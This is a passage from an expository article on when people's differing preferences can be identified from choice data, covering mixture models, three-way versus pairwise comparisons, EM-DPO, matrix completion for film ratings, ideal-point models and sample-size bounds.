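*a* = (*m*₃ − *m*₁*m*₂)/(*m*₂ − *m*₁²) and *b* = *m*₂ − *am*₁.

In the 20–80 population, the moments are 0.5, 0.29 and 0.173. That gives *a* = 0.7 and *b* = −0.06, so the win probabilities are 0.1 and 0.6. The average of 0.5 then implies shares of 20% and 80%.

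Once we know the types, we can calculate their average utility for any given *β*, however small the gap between the options. This doesn't contradict Aiyer and Shao's lower bound, because they put no limit on the number of types. That limit has to come from outside the data, since a population with more types could have the same three moments.

Sampling error is also a problem. With three answers from each of 1,000 people, the estimate of the lower win probability (0.1) would have a standard error of about 0.08.

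Questions with more possible answers can need fewer repeats. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022) proves that (2*K* − 1)/(*k* − 1) answers are enough if every set of *k* types is *linearly independent*, meaning that no type's answer probabilities are a weighted sum of the others' in the set. With two possible answers, *k* can't be more than 2, so this doesn't reduce the number of repeats. If all *K* types are linearly independent, three answers are enough.

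A theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in 1977 shows that three different questions can also replace three repeats. Each question has a number *k*, the largest for which any *k* types have linearly independent answer probabilities. With *K* types, if the three numbers total at least 2*K* + 2 and each person's answers are independent given their type, the answers determine the types and their shares. For three two-option questions, the total is at most 6, which is enough for two types if their win probabilities differ on every question.

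To identify more types, we can treat several two-option questions as one question with many possible answers. Three such questions have eight possible combinations of answers, which can be enough to make eight types linearly independent. Nine different questions, in three groups of three, can then identify eight types, whereas repeating a single question would take 15 answers. Using different questions also prevents people from repeating an answer they remember. But each type now has to describe people's preferences on all nine questions, so any other differences between people of the same type could look like additional types.

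## Does choosing among three options reveal more than choosing between two?

A service that can ask each user only one question can show three films or chatbot replies instead of two and ask which is best. Under some common models of choice, this reveals differences between users that one two-option comparison per user cannot, however many users answer.

### How opposite tastes cancel out

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives a short proof that single comparisons can fail to identify users' preferences. It assumes that a user's utility is a weighted sum of an option's measurable features, such as the length of a reply, with weights that differ between users. It also assumes that each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Economists call this combination the *random-coefficient logit model*.

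Suppose length is the only feature, and half the users give it a weight of *b* while the other half give it −*b*. If 88% of the first group pick the longer of two replies, then 12% of the second group do, and the overall result is 50–50. The same happens for every pair of replies and every value of *b*. The overall results are therefore the same whether users have strong and opposite views about length or none of them care about it.

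Uneven splits are affected too. Suppose 60% of users have a weight of 1 and 40% have a weight of −1. The 40% cancel out an equal share of the users with a weight of 1, so the win shares are the same as if 20% had a weight of 1 and 80% were indifferent. In general, single comparisons reveal only how many more users have a given weight than have its opposite.

### What the third option adds

Now suppose the service shows each user a short, a medium and a long reply, with lengths of −1, 0 and 1 on some scale. With three options, the logit model makes the probability of picking each one proportional to exp(utility), so

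P(medium) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b*) + exp(−*b*)).

The chance of choosing the medium reply is the same for *b* and −*b*, so the two groups no longer cancel out. People with strong views in either direction tend to pick the short or the long reply. The medium reply gets 33% of the choices if nobody cares about length, 24% if the two groups' weights are 1 and −1, and 12% if they are 2 and −2.

To see why this works more generally, we can expand the choice probabilities around the point where all options are equally good. With two options and a utility difference of *x*, the win probability is

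1/2 + *x*/4 − *x*³/48 + …

There are no even powers of *x*, so when we average over users, the result depends on the average weight and average cubed weight, but not on the average squared weight, which measures how strongly people feel in either direction.

With three options, let *u* be an option's utility minus the average utility of the three, and let *v* be the average of the three values of *u*². The probability of picking that option is approximately

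1/3 + *u*/3 + (*u*² − *v*)/6.

The last term contains squares, so the average squared weight now affects the shares. With two options, the corresponding values of *u* are *x*/2 and −*x*/2. Their squares are equal, so the squared term disappears.

The service could also break this symmetry without a third option, by paying people to pick the longer of two replies. If the payment is worth one unit of utility to everyone and the lengths differ by 1, 73% of users pick the longer reply when nobody cares about length, but only 61% do when half give length a weight of 2 and the other half give it −2.

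Asking each user to compare two replies twice also works. Chidambaram and colleagues say comparisons are insufficient for any finite number of answers per user, but their proof covers only one answer. If users with weights of 1 and −1 compare the long and short replies twice, independently, they pick the same one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for indifferent users. About ten users would be enough to make that gap twice its standard error, compared with about 100 users if each chose once among the three replies. However, users answer the three-way question only once, so they can't repeat a remembered answer.

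### When we can recover the whole distribution

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, prove that choices among three or more options can determine the entire distribution of weights, even if each user answers only once. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem, it has three further conditions:

- **The features vary enough.** They must take every combination of values in some region around zero. If longer replies are always more formal, we can't tell which of the two features people like. The region can be small, whereas related proofs needed some features to vary over a very large range.
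- **Users' weights are unrelated to the options they see.** Assigning replies at random achieves this. A film service that shows more horror films to horror fans does not.
- **Very large weights are rare.** If *m*(*k*) is the average of the *k*th power of the weights' size, the sum of *m*(*k*)^(−1/*k*) over all *k* must be infinite. This ensures that the moments determine the distribution. Normal and uniform distributions satisfy this condition, but the lognormal distribution does not.

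*Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (2020) shows that we can also recover the moments of the weights in a broader class of utility models.

Even when the conditions hold, some useful quantities are hard to estimate, such as the share of users who prefer shorter replies (those with a negative weight on length). *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) shows that such shares have "irregular" identification in Fox and colleagues' model, so estimates can't converge at the usual rate, at which four times as much data halves the error.

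The third option also can't show whether tastes vary between people or only from one occasion to the next. As with comparisons, the service needs repeated answers to tell which.

### Films that appeal to the same people

We can ask directly which options appeal to the same people, instead of describing the options by their features. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies this question using the *correlated probit model*, in which utilities follow a joint normal distribution. The distribution has a mean for each option and a covariance matrix, which lists how much each utility varies and how strongly each pair varies together.

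Suppose a film, its sequel and an unrelated film all have the same average utility and the same variance. Each film wins half its comparisons against each of the others, however their utilities are correlated. But when people choose among all three, the correlations affect the results. If the utilities of the film and its sequel have a correlation of 0.8, and neither is correlated with the utility of the unrelated film, the unrelated film gets 43% of the choices, because fans of the series split their choices between the other two. Without any correlation, each film would get 33%.

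Allowing the options to have different mean utilities doesn't solve the problem. With *n* options there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, but the means and covariances contain *n* − 2 more unknowns than there are pairs, even after we fix the arbitrary shift and scale of the utilities. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that for three or more options, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances always fit the same pairwise data.

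They also prove that three-way data identify the means and covariances up to shift and scale.

The proof for three options is geometric. Only differences in utility matter, so we can subtract each person's average utility from their three utilities and represent the person as a point on a plane. Along each of three lines through the origin, two of the options are equally good. These lines divide the plane into six equal slices, one for each ranking of the three options. The population forms an oval cloud of points, and the probability of each ranking is the share of the cloud in its slice.

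A pairwise comparison reveals only what share of the cloud is on each side of one line. If the cloud is centred on the origin, every line cuts it in half, whatever its shape. The shares in the six slices do depend on the shape, because a long, narrow cloud has more people in the slices that lie along its length.

To recover the shape, imagine stretching the plane until the cloud is round:

1. The win share for each pair reveals how far the corresponding line is from the centre of the cloud.
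2. Given those distances, the share of people in the wedge between two lines reveals the angle between them, since a wider angle always means a larger share.
3. We know the angles between the lines before the stretch, so we can work out how the plane was stretched and reverse it.

In the sequel example, the cloud is centred on the origin, so each share is the angle of its slice divided by 360 degrees. The unrelated film's two slices together cover 154 degrees, or 43% of the circle, instead of the 120 degrees they would cover without correlation.

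For more than three options, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues combine the results for different triples. Each triple has its own unknown scale, but the difference between two options must vary by the same amount in every triple that contains both, so triples that share a pair can be put on the same scale.

Although the paper describes best-of-three choices as sufficient, the proof uses the probabilities of complete rankings. To get these from best-of-three choices, we also need pairwise ones:

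P(A over B over C) = P(B over C) − P(B is best of the three).

With only three options, best-of-three choices alone provide two independent shares, which can't determine the model's four unknowns.

To estimate every mean and covariance for *n* options to within *ε*, the number of three-way rankings has to grow roughly as *n*²/*ε*². Each pair must appear in about 1/*ε*² answers, and each answer covers only three pairs, so no method based on triples can do much better. For 100 options, the researchers' method uses fewer than 10,000 of the 161,700 possible triples.

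This result describes how the amount of data needed grows, but not how much to collect in practice, because the guarantee also includes a factor of 1/*γ*²⁴, where *γ* is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three options. Three options have six possible rankings, so *γ* is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸.

### Tests on sushi, jokes and films

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested whether the extra information improves predictions. They used a user's ranking of four items to predict which of two others the user would prefer. In simulations with strong correlations and equal average utilities, a probit model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time. A probit model trained on pairs and an ordinary logit model were each right about 50%.

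The gains on real data were much smaller. The table shows the median accuracy in four datasets. It covers only films with at least 150,000 ratings for Netflix and at least 50,000 for MovieLens.

| Dataset | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Netflix | 61% | 56% | 61% |
| MovieLens | 59% | 55% | 59% |

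The best-of-three probit beat the pairwise probit every time, but beat the logit only on sushi. The logit ignores correlations, so learning them barely helped with this task. Trying to learn them from pairs made predictions worse, probably because the model fitted correlations that the data could not determine. The researchers attribute the modest gain over the logit to strong average preferences in these datasets, which often make the more popular item the right guess.

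Correlations may be more useful for choosing a set of options. The best menu of two kinds of sushi was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, both popular, under the logit, but sea urchin and ordinary tuna under the best-of-three probit. Sea urchin divides opinion, and people who like it tend to be less keen on tuna, so the second menu caters to more tastes. For menus of two or three items, those based on the best-of-three probit included the favourite sushi of more people.

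### A small number of preference types

If the population consists of a few preference types, single comparisons can reveal more than the example of opposite tastes suggests. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that pooled pairwise choices identify two Bradley–Terry types when there are at least five options, apart from exceptional cases. Five options give ten win shares for nine unknowns (four utility differences for each type, plus the share of people in the first type). Four options give only six win shares for seven unknowns. Four options are enough if people choose among three at a time.

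The exceptional cases have measure zero, which means that utilities picked at random would have zero probability of being one of them. Statisticians call such a model *generically identifiable*. Types with exactly opposite tastes are among the exceptions, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the earlier proof. But types that are nearly opposite could still take a huge amount of data to identify.

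Rankings provide more information than comparisons because they link several choices by the same person. In the *Plackett–Luce model*, a person picks a favorite with probabilities given by the logit formula, then picks again from the remaining options in the same way, and so on. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that *K* types are not identifiable with 2*K* − 1 or fewer options. Two types therefore need at least four options, and four are enough.

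Generic identifiability allows many more types. According to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), it holds for *n* ≥ 6 options if the number of types, *K*, is at most ⌊(*n* − 2)/2⌋!. With ten options, that allows 24 types, although exceptions are possible with six or more types.

Two types can be identifiable even if people don't rank every option. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) shows that each person's ordered top three is enough, as are ordered top twos combined with pairwise choices. Choices from sets of up to four options are also enough. All these results assume a particular model of how each type chooses. Without one, even choices from every possible set can fail to distinguish different populations, as in the transport example.

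### Sorting annotators into types

Chidambaram and colleagues apply these ideas to language models. Their method, EM-DPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without first fitting a separate reward model. EM-DPO trains several copies of the model, one for each preference type, by repeating two steps:

1. Estimate the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, based on how well each copy predicts their answers and how common the type is.
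2. Retrain each copy on everyone's answers, weighted by those probabilities, and update the estimated share of each type.

For example, suppose two types are equally common. If an annotator's answers have a probability of 0.3 under the first type and 0.1 under the second, the annotator has a 75% chance of belonging to the first.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, each with one of three personalities. The first and second personalities were exact opposites, and each was shared by 30% of users. Each user answered once, choosing the phrase that suited them best from either two or three options. The table shows how accurately the trained models predicted each group's choices.

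| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Adding a third phrase improved accuracy for the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but not for the third personality. All three scores remained well below what the researchers achieved when they knew each user's type. If each score comes from the 256 evaluation examples listed in the paper, its standard error is about 3 percentage points, so even the larger gain of 7 points is uncertain. A three-way choice also shows that the winner beat two other phrases instead of one, so some of the gain could come from the extra information in each answer.

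For each personality, the researchers scored whichever copy suited it best, so the results don't show whether the method could choose the right copy for a new user. The researchers also note that the method is sensitive to its starting point and that real preferences probably don't fall into a few distinct types.

Another test simulated users from four countries, who each answered 32 two-option questions about politics and other topics. EM-DPO was more accurate than a single model for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), but less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico.

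### Are three-way choices practical?

Neither team asked people to choose among three options. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated all their answers, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues constructed three-way choices from existing ratings and rankings. So their results can't show whether people choose among three options as carefully as between two. People might skim when a third chatbot reply gives them 50% more to read.

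If the extra effort adds noise, we will underestimate how strongly people feel. Suppose the weights on length are 2 and −2, but choosing among three replies doubles the spread of the noise. The medium reply's share will rise from 12% to 24%, and we will conclude that the weights are 1 and −1. Extra noise is a particular problem when we combine three-way and pairwise choices, as in the formula for ranking probabilities, because the formula assumes that both come from the same distribution of utilities.

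The position of the replies on the screen can also bias the estimates. Suppose 10% of users with weights of 2 and −2 always click the middle of the screen. If the medium reply is always there, its share will rise to 21%, and we will estimate weights of about 1.3 and −1.3. Showing the replies in random order brings the estimates to about 1.8 and −1.8. They are still too small because those users now choose a random reply, which makes the population look more indifferent than it is.

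Another weakness is the assumption that utility is a weighted sum of known features. If people care about humour and the model includes only length, we may attribute differences in humour to length or miss them altogether. Adding features reduces this risk, but the options then have to vary in more ways for us to tell the features apart. Chidambaram and colleagues leave open whether their identification results extend to other kinds of reward model. EM-DPO doesn't require weighted sums, so a company could use it on language-model replies without any guarantee that the types it finds are the only ones that fit the data.

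## When can other users' ratings replace repeated ones?

Film services rarely ask anyone to rate a film twice. They hold at most one rating per user and film, and none for most combinations. But if people's tastes have something in common, other users' ratings can partly replace repeated ones. Suppose 1,000 users all have the same probability of giving a film a thumbs up, and 730 of them do so. The probability is then about 73% for each of them, including Ann, who has rated it only once.

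The service has to work out which users are alike, and in what respect, from the same ratings. This is possible only if the full table of everyone's tastes is fairly simple.

### Tastes built from a few features

Suppose each film has a score on each of ten features, and each user has a weight for each feature. To get Ann's latent value for a film, we multiply each of the film's scores by her weight for that feature and add the results. The table of latent values, with a row for each user and a column for each film, then has a *rank* of at most 10. With 100,000 users and 10,000 films, the table has a billion entries, all determined by 1.1 million unknown numbers (ten weights per user and ten scores per film).

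The service can recover latent values without recovering the features themselves, by finding any weights and scores that reproduce the ratings. Suppose a film scores 3 for action and 1 for romance, and Ann's weights are 0.5 and 1, so her latent value is 2.5. We could instead describe the film by the sum of its two scores (4) and the difference between them (2). Weights of 0.75 and −0.25 then give 2.5 again, and the same conversion works for every user and film. Because the two descriptions are observationally equivalent, the service can predict which films Ann will like but can't tell from the ratings whether she cares about romance itself.

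Any reversible change of coordinates has the same effect. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models with this structure. It therefore interprets only each user's overall reward function and the part that all users share, not the individual features.

How many answers does each user have to give? Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, show that for a table of rank *r* the number of comparisons per user is roughly

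*r* × (1 + items/users).

In our example, this is 10 × (1 + 10,000/100,000), or 11, which is the 1.1 million unknown numbers divided among 100,000 users. Park and colleagues prove that about this many comparisons are necessary, and that they are also sufficient apart from constants and logarithms. Here the logarithms multiply the sufficient number by about 135, to about 1,500.

A service would still need far more if it modelled each user alone. Park and colleagues put that number at *r* × items × log(items), or about 920,000. The factor of *r* seems unnecessary for a single user, but the number would be about 92,000 even without it.

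The guarantee also requires that no combination of user and film appears too often in the comparisons. The error bound grows in proportion to the most extreme over-representation, so if a blockbuster appears 100 times as often as the average film, the bound is about 100 times as large. Because the bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, offsetting this would take 10,000 times as many comparisons. Real errors may be much smaller than the bound, but on most film services some films get far more attention than others.

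### Thumbs up or thumbs down

*1-Bit Matrix Completion* (Davenport, Plan and colleagues, 2012) studies services that collect only a thumbs up or thumbs down. In its model, a user gives a film a thumbs up when the latent value plus noise is zero or more, and the service sees at most one rating from each user for each film.

Without noise, the service could not recover the latent values, even from a complete table of rank 1. It would learn which values are positive, but any other rank-1 table with the same signs would produce the same thumbs. Noise with a known distribution solves this problem for the same reason that it makes Ann's comparisons more informative, but here the evidence comes from many users who each answer once instead of one person who answers many times.

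Davenport and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most proportional to

√(*r* × (users + items)/ratings),

so four times as many ratings halve the bound. They also show that if the noise is about as large as the latent values, the service loses almost nothing by collecting thumbs instead of exact numbers with noise added. If the noise is much smaller, nearly everyone gives a film the same answer and the bound becomes exponentially worse.

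One test of the method used film ratings from 1 to 5, each reduced to a single bit. The method performed significantly better than a standard one that used the original ratings. This may be because the standard method treats the rating levels as evenly spaced, which they may not be.

These results assume that the service sees a random selection of the ratings. Recovering the latent values themselves also requires assuming that none of them is too extreme. Otherwise, one user might love one film while every other entry in the table is zero, and the service would miss this unless it happened to see that rating.

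### A few preference types

Bresler, Chen and Shah (2014), in *A Latent Source Model for Online Collaborative Filtering*, assume that users belong to *k* preference types, and that everyone in a type has the same probability of liking each film. The service never recommends a film to the same user twice, so it gets no repeats. Their proof has two conditions:

- **No film is close to a coin toss.** Every probability of liking a film is at least Δ away from 50%.
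- **The types differ on enough films.** If we code a like as +1 and a dislike as −1, the average product of two users' ratings must be at most 4*γ*Δ² when they belong to different types, for some *γ* below 1.

If every probability is exactly Δ above or below 50%, the second condition requires two types to differ on at least (1 − *γ*)/2 of the films. This is because films on which they agree contribute 4Δ² to the average, and films on which they differ contribute −4Δ².

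Small differences between types are hard to detect. Suppose all the probabilities are 30% or 70%. Two users of the same type then give the same rating 58% of the time. If two types differ on half of the films, a user from each will agree 50% of the time, and it takes about 160 films in common to make the 8-point gap twice its standard error. If the types differ on only a tenth of the films, the two users will agree 56.4% of the time, and it takes about 3,900 films.

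Bresler and colleagues' algorithm therefore makes sure that users rate some of the same films. It occasionally gives everyone the next film from a shared random list, and occasionally gives each user a random film. The rest of the time, it recommends films that similar users liked. After a learning period, its recommendations are likable almost as often as if it had known everyone's tastes from the start. This requires the number of users to be at least proportional to the number of user types times the number of films, or on the order of 100,000 users for 10 types and 10,000 films.

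The learning period grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of *k* × films if *α*, which sets how quickly the exploration fades, is close to zero. But the period also includes a term of (4/*δ*)^(1/*α*), where *δ* is the shortfall the service will accept, and this term grows rapidly as *α* shrinks. With a shortfall of 10%, it is 1,600 recommendations per user when *α* is 0.5 and about 10¹⁶ when *α* is 0.1. The review *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) calls the set-up a toy model, and the result is better evidence that the approach can work than of how long it takes.

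Jo and Lee (2020), in *Discrete-Valued Latent Preference Matrix Estimation with Graph Side Information*, give a sharper answer for two types of equal size. When there are many more users than films, each user has to rate about

ln(users)/(*s* × *h*²)

films for the service to recover both types' tastes and classify every user correctly. Here *s* is the share of films on which the types differ, and *h* is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how different two probabilities are. For 30% and 70%, *h*² is 0.083. With 100,000 users, each would have to rate about 280 films if the types differ on half of them, and about 1,400 if they differ on a tenth. The second figure is only five times the first, whereas comparing two users directly took 25 times as many films. Pooling the ratings of many users reveals which films separate the types, and the service can then classify each user by those films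 alone.

Once the service knows the types of users, it needs few ratings to learn about a new film. Bresler and Karzand (2017), in *Regret Bounds and Regimes of Optimality for User-User and Item-Item Collaborative Filtering*, point out that if ratings contain no noise, showing the film to one user of each type reveals how everyone will react. If ratings are noisy, the service needs ratings from several users of each type, which replace repeated ratings from one person.

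### Ideal points

Ann may like films of about two hours and dislike both shorter and longer ones. A positive weight for length can't represent this, because it makes a longer film always better for her, other things being equal. *As you like it* (Massimino and Davenport, 2018) uses a model that can. Each film is a point in a space of features, and each user prefers films closer to their *ideal point* in that space.

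Each comparison shows which of two films is closer to the user's ideal point, so it rules out all possible ideal points on one side of the boundary halfway between them. If the service already knows where the films are, and the answers contain no noise, the number of comparisons needed to locate a new user to within a distance *ε* is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by *ε*. This number doesn't depend on how many films there are.

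The service may not know how much each feature matters. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) assumes that all users share a *metric*, a rule for how much each feature and each pair of features counts towards distance. With *d* features, the metric has *D* = *d*(*d* + 1)/2 unknown numbers, and each ideal point has *d*. One user alone must answer at least *D* + *d* comparisons, but if *K* users share the metric, the minimum is an average of *d* + *D*/*K* each. With ten features, that is 65 comparisons for one user, 11 each for 55 users and just over 10 each for 1,000 users.

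These counts assume that every answer reports exactly how much closer one film is than the other. Canal and colleagues show that the number of ordinary noisy comparisons needed grows in a similar way, though that number could be many times larger in practice. The films also have to be varied enough. If a user's ideal point is equally far from all of them, their comparisons contain no information about the metric.

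Canal and colleagues tested the method on 48 people's choices between pairs drawn from 37 colours, each described by three features. With fewer than 20 comparisons per person, a shared metric predicted choices slightly better than a separate metric for each person, but the separate metrics did better with many more comparisons. This suggests that people weighed the features differently.

In *Learning Preference Distributions From Distance Measurements*, Tatli, Nowak and Vinayak ask how much a service can learn if each user answers only once. Suppose users' ideal points are at five positions in a row. One group of users reports their distance from an item at position 2, and another group reports their distance from an item at position 3. A user who reports a distance of 1 from position 2 could be at position 1 or position 3. But if 40% of the group asked about position 3 report a distance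 of 0, then 40% of users are at position 3. If 50% of the other group report a distance of 1 from position 2, then 50% of users are at position 1 or position 3, so 10% must be at position 1.

Tatli and colleagues prove that, in one dimension and without noise, two items are always enough to recover the whole distribution of users' positions. Two items are also enough with noise, if the service knows the noise distribution and can mathematically reverse its effect. The service still can't determine an individual's position, but it can calculate how likely each possible position is. For example, without noise, someone who reports a distance of 1 from position 2 is four times as likely to be at position 3 as at position 1.

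If the service doesn't know how noisy the answers are, the method can fail. Suppose the two items are at positions 1 and 2. In one population, everyone's ideal point is at 3, but a sixth of answers are one step too low and a sixth are one step too high. In another, nobody makes mistakes, but a sixth of people have their ideal point at 2, two-thirds at 3 and a sixth at 4. Both populations give the same answers about both items.

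### Personal quirks look like noise

The same problem affects low-rank tables and preference types. Suppose the shared structure predicts that Ann and Ben will each give a western three stars, but both give it five. Ann would give it five every time because the film is set in her home town. Ben would normally give it three, but he was in a good mood. The service has the same data about both of them, so it cannot tell which rating reflects a stable preference.

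We can write each rating as

rating = shared part + quirk + noise,

where the *quirk* is a stable part of one person's liking for one film that the shared structure doesn't capture. If quirks are unrelated across users and films, single ratings reveal only the combined distribution of quirk and noise. A combined variance of 0.5 could be all noise, all quirk or any mixture of the two, and adding more users or films doesn't help.

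Repeated ratings can separate quirks from noise, because a user's quirks persist between ratings whereas noise varies. If we subtract the shared part from two ratings of the same film by the same user, the covariance of the remainders is the variance of the quirks. If that covariance is 0.2 and the combined variance of quirks and noise is 0.5, quirks account for 40% of the variance that the shared part leaves unexplained. With 1,000 users who each re-rate one film, that percentage would have a standard error of about three points. As with other repeated ratings, users' memory of their first rating would make the quirks' share look larger than it is.

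The theorems about shared structure remain true when people have quirks, but they apply only to the shared part. In Davenport and colleagues' model, each thumbs-up or thumbs-down depends on a latent value and one draw of noise. The data would look the same if that draw were a permanent part of the user's feelings about the film. The method would then recover the same table, but the table would not fully describe what the user likes. Similarly, if a preference type has a 70% probability of liking a film, 70% of its members may always like it while the rest never do.

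Adding features to the model can capture some quirks. If many users come from Ann's town, an eleventh feature might represent films set there. But if nobody else shares her quirk, other people's ratings contain no information about it. With enough features, the model could reproduce every rating exactly, and it would then treat all the noise as preference.

A service can choose the number of features by testing how well each version predicts held-back ratings. This reveals quirks that several people share, but it can't show how much of the remaining error comes from unshared quirks, so it can't show how close the predictions are to the accuracy ceiling.

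### Reward models with shared features

Companies that personalise language models have the same problem. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises the question of when we can identify different annotators' preferences from sparse, noisy and conflicting comparisons. A common approach is to learn a low-rank structure, with one set of features for replies and separate weights for each user.

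*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) finds that, for this approach to learn efficiently, users' weights must be diverse enough to cover every direction in the feature space that could change which reply is best for someone. Suppose replies differ in detail and humour, and every user cares exactly twice as much about detail. Their choices reveal only a combined score, which is enough to serve them but not a new user who cares only about humour. Kang notes that theories of transfer learning, where a system applies what it learned from one set of tasks to another, contain similar conditions.

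Kang measures success by *regret*, the total reward that users lose when the system doesn't give them their best reply. If the condition holds, a simple method that always acts on its current estimates keeps total regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If the condition fails, regret keeps growing at least logarithmically for every method in a broad class. The theorem assumes that each user's best reply beats any other by at least some fixed margin. It also assumes that every reward is exactly a weighted sum of the shared features, so it doesn't allow for quirks outside those features.

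Eldagla and colleagues looked for individual preferences in two real datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. They split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part. For 200 people in Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, removing the personal part changed prediction accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. In PRISM, weights fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than weights fitted to someone else.

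They then planted an artificial personal preference in the PRISM data to check whether the method could find it, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. This is good evidence that the method would have found strong preferences that its features could represent. The real preferences might still be too weak to detect with so few comparisons, or might depend on something the features don't capture. Repeated answers could show whether the model was missing stable differences between people.

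Eldagla and colleagues also correct part of the earlier evidence for personalisation. They could not reproduce the higher accuracies originally published for LoRe, an earlier method with shared features. Correspondence with LoRe's developers indicated that a bug in the data preparation had affected those figures.

### When people choose what to rate

Davenport and colleagues assume that the service sees a random selection of ratings, but people usually choose which films to watch. Suppose half of all users are horror fans who would give a horror film 4.5 stars on average, while the rest would give it 2. If 90% of the fans and 10% of the others watch and rate it, its average rating is 4.25, compared with 3.25 if every user rated it.

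Shared structure can correct this if the service can identify the horror fans from users' other ratings. It can then average the ratings within each group and weight the two groups equally, which gives 3.25. This works only if the fans who watched the film like it no more than the other fans would have. In general, once we know the shared part of a user's taste, knowing whether they chose to watch a film must not help us predict how they would rate it.

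Quirks can easily break this assumption. Suppose half the horror fans would like a film one star more than the shared structure implies, and the other half one star less. If only the first half watch it, its ratings will be one star too high. Ratings alone can't distinguish this from a case where every fan would like the film one star more and half of them happened to watch it.

The safest remedy is to have randomly chosen users rate randomly chosen films, as the exploration steps in Bresler and colleagues' algorithm do. Their model assumes that users watch and rate everything the service recommends. In practice, people who dislike horror may refuse to watch a horror film, and its ratings will again come only from those who expect to enjoy it.

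### Feedback from recommendations

Recommendations influence which films people watch, and therefore which ratings the service learns from next. They can also influence the ratings themselves, as in the MovieLens experiment, where users' ratings moved towards the predictions they were shown.

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, try to remove this influence using only a single snapshot of the ratings. They treat the observed table as the sum of true ratings and the recommender's contribution, and note that we can't separate the two without strong assumptions. They make five:

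1. The recommender works from similarities between items in the observed ratings, and adds to the table when users follow its suggestions and agree with them.
2. Whether a user does so is random, and we can replace it with its average effect.
3. The recommender barely changes each user's average rating or the overall size of each item's ratings.
4. One number, *α*, describes its influence, which becomes *α*², *α*³ and so on in later rounds.
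5. This influence is weak enough for the total effect to stay finite.

Under these assumptions, the feedback leaves the patterns of taste in the table unchanged but exaggerates their strength:

observed strength = true strength/(1 − *α* × true strength²).

If *α* is 0.5, a pattern with a true strength of 1 doubles to 2, while one with a true strength of 0.5 grows by only 14%. The recommender therefore makes dominant patterns look more dominant. Reversing the formula recovers the true strengths, and therefore the true ratings up to a scaling factor.

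However, someone has to supply *α*, because an observed strength of 2 could be a true strength of 1 with an *α* of 0.5, or a true strength of 2 with no feedback. The "true" ratings also include the influence of advertising and friends, so they may differ from latent preferences even if *α* is right.

A service that runs its own recommender can measure the recommender's influence directly instead of working from a snapshot. It can recommend randomly chosen films to a random sample of users, without showing them a predicted rating, and compare their ratings with everyone else's. Some of those recommendations would be bad.

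## How much data does it take to tell two preference models apart?

A service that recommends random films to measure its own influence will show some people films they don't enjoy, so it has reason to stop once it has enough answers. The number it needs depends on how much the competing models' predictions of those answers differ, which depends on the questions it asks. Some pairs of models make the same predictions for each question taken alone, so the service has to ask each person more than one question to tell those models apart.

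### How error falls with the number of answers

Suppose Ann picks A over B with probability either 0.6 or 0.4, and we initially consider both equally likely. The *total variation distance* between two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event, which here is 0.2. After one answer, our best guess is the model that makes that answer more likely, and we will be wrong with probability (1 − 0.2)/2, or 40%. If the two possibilities are instead 0.9 and 0.1, the distance is 0.8 and we will be wrong 10% of the time.

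To see what happens with more answers, we need the *Chernoff information*. *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a New Inequality Relating f-Divergences* (2015) defines it, for two models P and Q, as

C = −min ln Σ P(*x*)^*λ* × Q(*x*)^(1 − *λ*),

where the sum covers all possible answers *x*, and the minimum is over values of *λ* from 0 to 1. The sum measures how much the models overlap. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no possible answer in common. The overlaps of independent answers multiply, so after *n* answers the probability of choosing the wrong model falls roughly as exp(−*nC*). Chernoff's theorem, which *Applications of Information Theory* (2016) sets out, says that no way of deciding can achieve a faster exponential rate.

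In Ann's case, the overlap is smallest at *λ* = ½, where it equals 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)). Each further answer eventually multiplies the error by about 0.98 if the two possibilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and by 0.6 if they are 0.9 and 0.1. The best rule is to go with the majority of her answers.

| Possible win probabilities | Total variation distance | Chernoff information | Answers needed for 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
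| 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.02 | about 65 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.09 | about 15 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 3 |

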